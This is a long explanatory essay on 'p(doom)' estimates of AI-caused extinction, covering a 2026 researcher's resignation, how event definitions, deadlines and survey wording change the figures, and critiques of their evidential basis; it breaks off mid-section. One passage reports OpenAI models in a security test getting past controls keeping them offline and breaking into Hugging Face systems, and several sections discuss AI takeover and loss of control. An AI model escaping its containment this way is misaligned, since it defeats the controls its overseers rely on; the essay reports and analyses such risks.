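# Estimates of the probability of AI doom: why they are hard to evaluate, and how far trust in experts can replace checking them

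## What a probability of doom is and who publishes one

P(doom) is a person's or group's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. AI researchers, company heads and forecasters publish such figures, which range from close to zero to above 99%. The term circulated inside the AI industry for years before most other people heard of it, many of them in September 2026 because of a figure in a single post.

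### The week of 8 September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. In a post on X he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out the argument behind the phrase, which is that the safety work at both companies is real but too weak to withstand the pressure on it, that researchers carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. Coxon also wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he did not give a probability.

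The probability came from Evan Hubinger, a colleague of Coxon's who stayed at Anthropic. He leads alignment science there, and alignment is the problem of making an AI system's behaviour and aims match what humans want. Hubinger replied the same evening that Coxon was correct, and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

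Coxon's post had over 110 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) put the count above 150 million a day later. CBS News put Hubinger's figure in its headline. Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to Keir Starmer, soon cited Hubinger in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI, the British radio station Gaydio reported.

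Some reports dropped or changed parts of the claim. Hubinger had called the risk from existing models "low", as PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) noted, and was worried about AI that soon improves itself. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), attributed the 10% to Coxon. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger correctly but then gave the deadline as 2030, although a decade from the post ends in 2036. If the danger is the same every year, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, and 10% by the end of 2030 is more than twice that.

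### The first objections

Some critics questioned the speakers' motives. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the UN on AI, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" as AI companies head for the stock market. That explanation does not fit Coxon well, since Forlini reports that he gave up his Anthropic shares when he left. Hubinger still works there, so the same defence does not cover him. But Axios points out that prominent figures in the field had been giving similar odds for years, long before any share sale. A person's motive for making a claim is also weak evidence about whether the claim is true.

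Others asked for particulars. The journalist Taylor Lorenz wanted "actual proof and receipts", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News pointed out that Coxon had revealed nothing non-public about either company. GDN Online noted that Hubinger's post did not explain how AI would wipe people out. The editors of Axios called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but in the same item thought it reckless not to take seriously people who see unreleased models. An outsider who accepts both points is in a difficult position, because the insiders' access to what others cannot see is a reason to listen to them and also a reason nobody else can check their claims.

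A few critics disputed what the danger was. In July, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test had got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and broken into systems at the AI start-up Hugging Face. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that the incidents so far "have generally been security incidents", the kind of problem his profession knows how to work on, though he would not predict the future. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Newport attributed the danger to one narrow product, agents that have hacking tools and few safety checks and run for days without supervision. Newport does not believe such agents can become superintelligent on their own, which is a reason for a lower probability of doom than Hubinger's, but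 Newport does not give a figure.

The most important objection here is to the number itself. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that stating a probability implies both expertise and evidence, and that neither exists, because nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Shendruk calls the figure "a hunch with a percent sign", backed by reputation instead of data. Later in the month Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, made the same complaint about Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, who had given similar odds. According to 澎湃新闻, in *“我爱辛顿，但我恨他的预测”，黄仁勋驳斥辛顿* (2026), Huang said the figure was one famous scientist's intuition, and that the scientist's authority made it misleading to the public.

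Asked about the 10% estimate on the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September, Hinton called it "not unreasonable" but conceded that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Harford (2026) quotes the remark in *The problem with P(doom)* and asks what a sensible estimate would look like. According to 凤凰网, Hinton also said in the same interview that a figure of only 1% would be silly. If nobody knows how to make the estimate, it is hard to see what rules out 1%.

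### Credence and frequency

The word "probability" covers two different things, and people often confused them in the September quarrel. If you roll a fair die 6,000 times, a six will come up about 1,000 times. One in six is the frequency of sixes, which anyone can measure by rolling the die enough times. It is also the sensible degree of belief that the next roll will be a six. A degree of belief expressed as a probability is called a credence, and with dice we can take the credence directly from the frequency.

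Hubinger's 10% is a credence, or degree of belief. It cannot be a frequency or be based on one, because the ten years after September 2026 will happen only once and there are no comparable decades in which to count extinctions. The number can be understood by comparison with a known chance. Someone whose credence is above 10% thinks the event is more likely than drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. Gold and Shendruk are right that nobody measured the 10%. Gold draws a contrast with epidemiologists during COVID, who had earlier outbreaks and known biological mechanisms to go on, and Shendruk draws one with weather forecasts and air-crash statistics.

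Credences about a one-off event can still be better or worse, and one requirement is that they be consistent with each other. Someone who gives a 10% probability to extinction by 2036 cannot consistently give 5% to extinction by 2100, because the longer period contains the shorter one. They also cannot give 5% to existential catastrophe by 2036, because extinction is one form of it.

A second requirement is that the credence should move with evidence, and by the right amount. Bayes' rule states the amount in terms of odds:

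odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the catastrophe is coming, divided by its probability if it is not. A credence of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose a laboratory test gives a worrying result that is three times as probable in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Multiplying the odds by 3 gives 3 to 9, a credence of 25%. If someone saw that result, agreed about the ratio and stayed at 10%, others could point out the mistake.

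These rules still allow very different credences. Suppose two people see the same test and agree on the same ratio of three, but one starts from 0.1% and the other from 50%. The first moves to about 0.3% and the second to 75%, and both have followed the rule exactly. The ratio is usually a judgement too. So a credence can be reasonable in the thin sense of being consistent and responsive to evidence, while another reasonable person's is hundreds of times smaller. Whether it is reasonable in a fuller sense depends on the starting point and the reasons for it.

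This makes Hinton's two remarks easier to reconcile. A person may have grounds for thinking an extreme figure too confident but no method for choosing among the figures in between. Hinton describes his own number as more a warning than a forecast. Answering Huang in an October interview with the *Guardian*, summarised in 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), he denied that he was predicting anything. He said nobody would get into a car if told it had a 10% chance of rolling over. According to Axios, 10% can be shorthand inside the laboratories for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety giving one-in-ten odds that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe.

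Gold accepts that subjective probabilities are useful for comparing and updating beliefs. He objects to announcing them to people who will assume they are based on data. This is a fair worry about how people interpret the number, and the public reaction supports it, but it leaves open whether the credence is a good one.

### Where the figures come from

The best-known estimates come from named individuals. Besides Hubinger and Hinton, people often cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, whose estimates are both near the top of the range. The estimate from Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, is near the bottom. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects several of these estimates. Some can be traced to the person's own words much more firmly than others.

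| Person | Date | Event and deadline | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | 8 September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | above 10% | own post, quoted by Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 12 August 2026 | "doom", no event or deadline given | 10–20% | CNN interview, reported by Scribner |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 9 September 2026 | AI kills all humans, in reply to the 10% claim | 10% "not unreasonable" | BBC interview, quoted by Harford |
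| Geoffrey Hinton | October 2026 | human extinction in the coming decades | 10–20% | *Guardian* interview, reported by 凤凰网 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | listed September 2026 | human extinction, no deadline given | above 95% | list by Shendruk, no source given |
| Roman Yampolskiy | reported September 2026 | "doom", no event or deadline given | 99.99% | reported by Scribner |
| Yann LeCun | reported September 2026 | "doom", no event or deadline given | none; "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | own post, quoted by Scribner |

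Only Hubinger's row combines a precise event, a deadline and the author's own words. The two highest figures are the least documented, and they deserve less weight as quotations until someone ties them to a dated statement. LeCun gives a comparison rather than a number, and converting it would first require a probability of nuclear holocaust. He regards any guess as a wild one, and Hinton told CNN that anyone giving such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". In a separate session, which Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* summarises, Hinton gave a 20% probability of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years and called it a gut feeling. Company heads publish figures too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, for example, gives 25% for things going "really, really badly".

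Other estimates come from surveys, in which many AI researchers answer the same question. One survey that Shendruk cites had thousands of respondents. Surveys usually report a pooled estimate, a single probability computed from many people's answers, such as the mean or median. Forecasting panels are smaller and require more work from each member. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people, including specialists and experienced forecasters, answer the same questions about the likelihood of threats to humanity.

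The newest source of estimates is the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project described by Harford and involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. In it, AI systems rather than people estimate the chance of AI-caused disasters, from the loss of a thousand lives up to the death of 10% of the world's population. The largest of these is a global catastrophe, which forecasting studies define as an event that kills more than 10% of the people alive. That is not the same as doom. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), humanity could eventually recover from a catastrophe on that scale, but not from an existential one.

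These sources draw on two kinds of authority, domain experts and superforecasters. A domain expert is chosen for knowledge of a subject, such as machine learning or AI safety, rather than for forecasting scores. A superforecaster is a generalist chosen for high measured accuracy on short-run questions. Hubinger and Hinton are domain experts, and the September coverage reported no forecasting score for either of them.

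Most people who read Hubinger's post were outsiders, without the training or access to judge the technical case. Gold suspects that many of them heard "10%" from someone with "alignment science" in his title and took it for an expert estimate. Deference is adopting an expert's credence because it is the expert's, without checking the grounds for it. People defer to doctors and structural engineers every day and are mostly right to. It is less clear that they should defer on p(doom). That depends on whether an outsider can check such a number and, if not, whether trust in the people who state it can replace checking.

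## What event the number refers to, and how wording changes it

Nobody can check a p(doom) without knowing which event it refers to. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two other researchers' figures beside Hubinger's 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction at about 50% and set no deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation and no coordinated slowdown.

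One person could hold all three estimates, 10%, 50% and 70%, without contradiction. Suppose that person thinks there is a 15% chance of three years without regulation or slowdown. Then 15% × 70% gives a 10.5% chance of extinction within three years by that route alone. That already satisfies Hubinger's "above 10%" for the decade, and it is compatible with 50% over all future time. The three researchers may well disagree, but their figures alone don't show it. To compare them, a reader has to know the event, deadline, condition and cause that each researcher had in mind.

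### The event

Some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, as Scribner notes, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. This choice makes a large difference to the estimate, even among the same forecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, participants estimated the probability of two events by 2100 from all causes, not only AI. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that domain experts' median estimates were 6% for extinction and 20% for a global catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of people. Superforecasters' medians were 1% and 9%. Moving from extinction to catastrophe roughly triples the experts' figure and multiplies the superforecasters' by nine. It also narrows the apparent gap between the two groups from sixfold to about twofold.

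Other studies use a much lower threshold for catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. A "catastrophic" outcome could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single bad hurricane can cost that much. The experts thought that under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks each had a more than 10% chance of causing such an outcome within five years. A headline saying that experts see a 10% chance of AI catastrophe by 2030 would be accurate but would have almost nothing to do with Hubinger's claim.

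Disempowerment is harder to define than a death toll. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sorts scenarios by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). It uses these to distinguish three degrees of loss of control, and an existential catastrophe must be at the far end of both scales. Someone who gives a probability for "loss of control" without saying how severe or persistent it would be could mean a passing incident or the end of human self-government.

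People often asked Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, for the probability of a really bad outcome from AI. In 2023 he answered several versions of the question together, and his figures varied widely. By "powerful AI" he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Event | Christiano's figure, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| AI systems that humans built take over | 15% |
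| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, with or without a takeover | 20% |
| AI systems take over, including those that earlier AI systems built | 22% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

Christiano's 46% consists of 22% for takeover, another 9% for mass death without takeover, and 15% for other permanent damage, such as a lasting dystopia. Most people survive in half of the takeover cases, so the total for mass death is 20%, with 11% from takeover and 9% from other causes. A journalist who wanted Christiano's p(doom) could have accurately reported 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%. Christiano also warned that the numbers were very rough and that he might answer the same question with 33%, 50% or 66% on different days, so the gap between 20% and 22% is not meaningful.

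In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and gave new figures in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*. This time he estimated the probability of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which he put at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He added that most people could die if humanity permanently loses control of superintelligence.

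Christiano's 15% from 2026 covers only the period to September 2029, whereas his 2023 figures, which included 15% and 46%, had no calendar deadline. It would therefore probably be wrong to conclude from the repeated 15% that his view had not changed in three years, or from the drop from 46% to 15% that he had become much calmer. He wrote that he "now" saw a meaningful risk in the very near term, which suggests that he had become more worried. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, presented the statement as support for a warning about extinction, although Christiano gave no probability of extinction in it.

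### Dario Amodei's 25%

Amodei's figure has changed more in the retelling. In September 2025, Axios chief executive Jim VandeHei interviewed him on stage in Washington and, according to an Axios post that Windows Central reproduced, asked for the probability that AI "ends in disaster". Amodei said he hated the term p(doom), then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well".

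Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported those words and defined p(doom) as the probability of things going wrong with AI, "specifically that it destroys humanity". Three months before the interview, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had applied the same definition to his earlier range of 10–25%. Windows Central wrote of a 25% chance of AI "dooming us all", and TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* wrote of a "society-ending disaster". A year later, The Washington Times (2026) described the same 25% as a chance of catastrophic consequences that include loss of human control, severe job disruption and dangerous misuse, though few people would call severe job disruption doom.

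Amodei does not mention extinction in any of these quotations. He was just as vague in Fortune (2023), where he gave "maybe 10% or 20%" as the chance that "this will go wrong". The Axios reading has some support, because VandeHei asked for a p(doom) and Amodei answered without redefining it. But his 25% and 75% add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for futures in between. If "really, really badly" meant extinction alone, Amodei would have to believe that every future in which humanity survives goes really, really well, including one under a permanent dictatorship. He was more likely dividing the future loosely into bad and good. If so, his probability of extinction is at most 25% and may be a good deal lower, and reports that treat the 25% as his probability of extinction misstate his estimate.

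### The deadline

Many forecasting questions run to 2100, while Hubinger's estimate ends in 2036. Someone who wants to compare the two needs an assumption about how the risk spreads over time, and the simplest is that it stays constant. If p is the risk in each decade, for a humanity that has survived until then, the risk over n decades is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

About 7.4 decades lie between September 2026 and the end of 2100. If the risk is a constant 10% per decade, the chance of getting through them all is 0.9 to the power of 7.4, or about 46%, so the risk by the end of 2100 is about 54%. By the same formula, a 5% risk by 2100 is equivalent to about 0.7% per decade. On this assumption, the rate implied by "10% within a decade" is about fourteen times the rate implied by "5% by 2100", although the stated probabilities differ only by a factor of two.

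A constant rate suits dangers such as asteroid strikes, where one decade is much like the next, but it may suit AI badly. Suppose superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving by 2036, is nearly certain to arrive by 2100, and has a 20% chance of causing extinction, always soon after it arrives. Then the risk is 10% by 2036 but only 20% by 2100, because if humanity survives the arrival, it is safe afterwards. In 2023, Christiano similarly put almost all of his takeover probability within ten years of powerful AI.

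Uncertainty about the rate also matters. Someone might think AI is equally likely to carry a 20% risk per decade or no risk at all. They would also give 10% for the first decade, but each decade that humanity survives is evidence that AI is harmless, so their total by 2100 is about 40%. The same 10% by 2036 can therefore go with 20%, 40% or 54% by 2100, depending on assumptions that people rarely mention when they state a p(doom).

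The yearly risk can also rise. At a steady 4% a year, the risk over three years would be 11.5%, but Christiano's 2026 figure for three years was 15%. To reach 15% from a first-year risk of 4%, the yearly risk has to rise to about 6% in the second and third years. This fits his argument that AI may soon automate AI research and speed up its own development. If the yearly risk then stayed at 6%, the total risk by 2036 would be well over 40%, but his statement doesn't imply that it would stay there.

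### The condition

A conditional probability is a probability on the assumption that something else happens. To turn one into an overall p(doom), a person has to weigh both branches, here the one where the condition C holds and the one where it does not:

P(doom) = P(C) × P(doom if C) + P(not C) × P(doom if not C)

In Williams' 70% estimate, the condition C is that there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Suppose C has a 50% chance and the risk is 10% if governments or companies do act. The overall figure is then 35% + 5% = 40%. If C has only a 20% chance, the figure is 14% + 8% = 22%. People who agree entirely about the technology can therefore give very different values for p(doom) because they disagree about politics.

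Christiano put the probability of a takeover by AI systems that humans build at 15%, allowing for the efforts people would actually make to prevent it. In discussion he put it at about 50% if nobody made any effort. He granted that this condition was seriously unclear, since it is hard to separate efforts to avoid takeover from an ordinary company's wish for a product that works.

The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also answered under two conditions. With "pragmatic mitigations" in place, they gave five risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophe, down from 18. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts saw a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two more of the largest democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040. Without that condition, the median forecaster expected the number of authoritarian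 states among the largest economies to stay about the same. A news item that left out "if AI progress is rapid" would misstate the forecast.

A single word can add a condition. The organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a question that AI Impacts, a research group, had put to AI researchers in 2023, but added the word "unimpeded" in brackets. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's mean answer before the event was 50.5%, against 16.2% among the researchers. The added word is one likely reason for the gap. The study also lists others, including that the audience had chosen to attend a talk on this subject, that they answered in broad bands instead of exact figures, and that AI had progressed for two more years. With so many differences, nobody can tell how much of the gap is due to disagreement.

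### The cause

Scribner describes two broad paths to catastrophe. People could use very powerful AI as a weapon, or they could lose control of it. An estimate may cover both paths or only one. Hubinger's post appeared in a discussion of AI that escapes human control, but "AI kills all humans" would also be true if a terrorist group used an obedient AI system to design a plague that killed everyone.

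Loss of control and catastrophe can each occur without the other. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares loss of control without catastrophe to computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. It also notes that misuse, or the failure of a system on which too much depends, could be catastrophic even if people remained in control. Adding the two probabilities therefore double-counts futures in which both happen, and treating them as the same number leaves out futures in which only one does.

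Forecasters may also disagree about which deaths to attribute to AI. Of Christiano's 20% for mass death, 11 points came from takeover. The other nine came from causes such as more destructive war or terrorism, either as a direct result of building AI or in the upheaval soon afterwards. If AI speeds up all of science and a weapon from that period kills most people, one forecaster may attribute the deaths to AI and another to war. Christiano said he would not describe deaths from some other technology in such a period as "from AI". His probability of mass death from AI is between 11% and 20%, depending on how many of those nine points a reader counts.

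### Four versions of a survey question

Wording can change people's answers even when the meaning stays nearly the same, and it can move them in the opposite direction from the one a change in meaning should produce. The best evidence of this among AI researchers comes from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, led by Katja Grace and reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

Grace's team randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the broad version, the cause was "future AI advances". In a narrower one, it was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third version repeated the broad wording and added a deadline of 100 years. In a separate question, respondents were told to assume high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that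 do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among possible long-run outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
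| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Extremely bad" outcomes, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

The narrower version got the higher median. That is incoherent, because catastrophes from AI advances include those that happen when people cannot control advanced AI, as well as others, such as those from deliberate misuse. The probability of the broad event therefore cannot be lower. No individual contradicted themselves, since nobody saw both versions. But with random groups of this size, the median for the broad version should be at least as high unless the wording itself affects people's answers.

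Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Medians can exaggerate a small shift because many people answer in round numbers, so the middle answer can jump from 5% to 10%. The means avoid this problem, and they differ by 3.2 points with a standard error of about 1.2, which would seldom happen by chance. The 2022 survey, with far fewer answers, also had medians of 5% and 10%, in the same order. The phrase "inability to control" may plausibly bring a particular story to mind, and people tend to find an event more likely when it comes with a story than when it is described only as a general category.

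The 100-year deadline left the median at 5% and lowered the mean by less than two percentage points. Respondents may believe that nearly all the danger falls within the next century, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline. We can't tell which from the survey.

The last row of the table is stranger because its mean was 9.0%, far below the 16.2% for the broad question. Its question assumes that high-level machine intelligence exists, which should raise the probability of disaster, if anything, and "extremely bad" covers more than extinction. The mean was likely lower because people had to divide 100 points among the outcomes, so every point they gave to disaster had to come from another outcome.

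Grace is more favourable in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Because all four medians are 5% or 10%, she considers it a robust finding that the median researcher gives at least a 5% chance of extinction or something similar. This is fair for the medians, and it is good evidence that these researchers don't regard the danger as negligible when asked for a percentage, but it is much weaker evidence for a particular figure. Grace also concedes that "extinction or similar" doesn't show how much of the probability is for literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other outcomes, and she thinks the extinction share may be low. Reporters who shorten the result to "researchers see a 5% risk of extinction" are therefore describing a narrower event than the one the estimate covers.

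### Percentages and "1 in X"

All four of those questions asked for percentages. In 2023, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tried another format, and the answers changed by far more than any in the AI Impacts results. When they first asked 912 college graduates for percentages, the median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction by AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw ten examples of known chances, including 1 in 2 for tails on a coin, 1 in 300,000 for dying by lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming president of the United States, and then filled in the X in "1 in X". The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI.

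For AI, the estimate dropped from 1 in 50 to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000, with no new evidence about AI in between. Karger's team had changed both the form of the answer and the examples, so the result does not show which change caused the drop. The examples may have pulled people towards tiny numbers, but asking for a percentage may equally pull them towards whole numbers between 1 and 99.

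Earlier research on risk gives some reason to distrust both answers. According to the institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, people tend to treat very unlikely events as impossible until asked about them, and then overestimate their probability. That would make 2% too high. But the "1 in X" format also has a known fault. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) cites studies in which people took the bigger number for the bigger risk, so that 1 in 700 seemed more likely than 1 in 500. Anyone who made that mistake while filling in X would have written a larger number to express a higher risk.

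Grace argues against the suggestion that AI researchers' 5% might also stand for a tiny probability. Someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if those answers were sincere and the 5% answers were confused. She also points out that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher figures, although they have had more chances to compare AI with other unlikely events. She knows of only one observation of the effect, and even if it is real, the "1 in X" answers are not necessarily better.

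Her last point is right, and the percentage answers need not be the better ones either. Her argument about whole numbers is less convincing, because Karger's public sample could also have written 0 or 1, and its median for extinction was 5%. Her observation about people who have thought more is also weak, because those who find the danger credible are more likely to spend time on it. Still, the groups do differ. A member of the public who has never considered the question may have no credence until a survey prompts one, while a researcher with a settled view already has something to report. A member of the Forecasting Research Institute's staff, commenting in a personal capacity under the institute's announcement, made the same guess about the experts and superforecasters in its tournament. It remains a guess until someone gives AI researchers the "1 in X" question with the same examples.

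### What a usable estimate must state

A usable p(doom) needs a calendar date and a defined event with a threshold, such as the death of every human or of more than 10% of them. It should also be clear whether the figure already allows for regulation and other efforts to prevent the event, and whether it includes misuse by people or only AI out of control. If the speaker has a range in mind, both ends are needed. Hubinger's "above 10%" has no upper end, so it fits an estimate of 11% as well as one of 90%. Christiano's 15% over three years comes closer to meeting these requirements, because he calls it an all-things-considered risk and specifies loss of control as the event, though he doesn't say how complete that loss has to be. Amodei's 25% has no date or defined event, and converting the figure can't supply them.

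A survey result should come with the exact question, the answer format and any examples that respondents saw beforehand. Without those details, a reader who saw Karger's figures of 2% and 1 in 30 million separately could not tell that both came from the same sample of the public.

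## What evidence the estimates rest on

A p(doom) estimate can specify a clear event and a firm date and still be a guess. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that all the published figures are guesses.

They begin by saying that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by counting how often similar things happened in the past, by deriving it from a reliable model of the process, or by relying on judgement. For human extinction by AI, they argue, no past cases are similar enough to count and no model is good enough to calculate from. That leaves judgement, which is guesswork without cases or a model to support it. They conclude that governments should not base policy on the figures, but that is a separate question, since a number too weak for one purpose can be good enough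 for another.

### Frequencies, models and judgement

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers. Those drivers are the reference class, the past cases used to estimate the chance of a new one. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no reference class is exactly right and that the problem with AI is one of degree. Choosing a different set of drivers might change an insurer's estimate by 20%. Political events leave more room for choice. When Greece seemed about to leave the euro in 2015, a forecaster could have treated it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. The possible reference classes for AI are even less like the event being forecast, and none of them helps much in estimating whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

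Even plentiful data may not give a usable frequency. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal took a record of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, whose death tolls follow a regular curve, and extended the curve to the whole human population. This gave a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack kills everyone in the next 50 years, a figure titotal advises against taking seriously. The data cover death tolls across three orders of magnitude and the extension covers seven more, so a slight downward bend in the curve would make the figure a thousand times smaller, and new weapons could make it much larger. The same exercise with deaths caused by AI would probably give a tiny probability, but it would apply to today's systems rather than the ones that worry people.

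A model can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help to show how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor think this works only because an asteroid is a purely physical system. The nearest equivalent for AI rests on the assumption that a human-level system will need about as much computation as a human brain, and on an assumed figure for how much the brain uses. Even if both assumptions are right, the model only helps to estimate when powerful AI will arrive, and doesn't give a probability of losing control of it.

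Their doubts about models also apply to better-studied dangers. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed published estimates of existential threats, including several of the risk that research on modified flu viruses starts a pandemic. Two of the flu estimates used the same simple model but differed by a factor of more than ten million.

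So the premises about frequencies and models hold up well, but the premise about judgement is more open to dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence for it is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction by AI before 2100, with the middle half of their answers between 0.25% and 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less. The groups still disagreed after months of argument. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the participants' written reasons and found no quantitative models of how things would go wrong, only speculation of the kind anybody might offer, such as an AI that cools the planet to help its computers and wipes out humanity by accident.

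A forecaster with no model of the whole event may still have some evidence about parts of it, such as how fast AI improves, how test systems behave and how companies respond to accidents. The forecaster has to combine this evidence by judgement, so the estimate will be much less reliable than an insurer's figure, but it will still carry some information. titotal compares this to guessing the population of Tanzania. Someone who has never looked it up still knows that it is well above ten people and well below a trillion. Common knowledge keeps that guess within a few orders of magnitude, but a probability of extinction has no such limits. In one survey, AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction in the next five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

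Some ways of using judgement are also better than others. Beard and colleagues rated the methods in their review on rigour, treatment of uncertainty, ease of use for a small research group, and usefulness for policy and communication.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model extrapolating from past data | low | low | high | low |
| Fault tree, a map of the failures that combine to cause a disaster | medium | low | medium | medium |
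| Bayesian network, a fault tree that allows for links between failures | medium to high | high | low | medium |
| Established scientific model, adapted to extreme cases | high | high | very low | high |
| One person's judgement | low to medium | very low | high | low |
| Average of many experts' judgements | medium | low | medium | low |

Every source on AI in the review relied on subjective opinion. The reviewers recommend wider use of structured methods such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer, consider one another's reasoning and answer again. As a much easier step, they suggest that individuals set out their assumptions so that others can change one and see how it affects the result. In 2020 they knew of nobody who had done this well for existential risk.

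Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no published figure deserves any trust, that doesn't show that the probability is small. They favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, but they also write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A reader objected under the essay that the uncertainty applies in both directions. This seems right, because if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that a policy raises it. Narayanan and Kapoor defend their position by arguing that people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof, but that is a principle about legitimate government, not evidence about how likely extinction is.

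Narayanan and Kapoor also have some sense of how large the probability is. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist with a p(doom) of 15%, they replied that this was about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist. Their reply implies a limit of about 0.015%, which is based on no more data than Khan's estimate.

### Choosing a reference class

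The choice among reference classes can be worth more than any piece of evidence about AI. A simple rule that goes back to the mathematician Laplace makes this visible. If an event has happened k times in n cases, the chance that it happens in the next case is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

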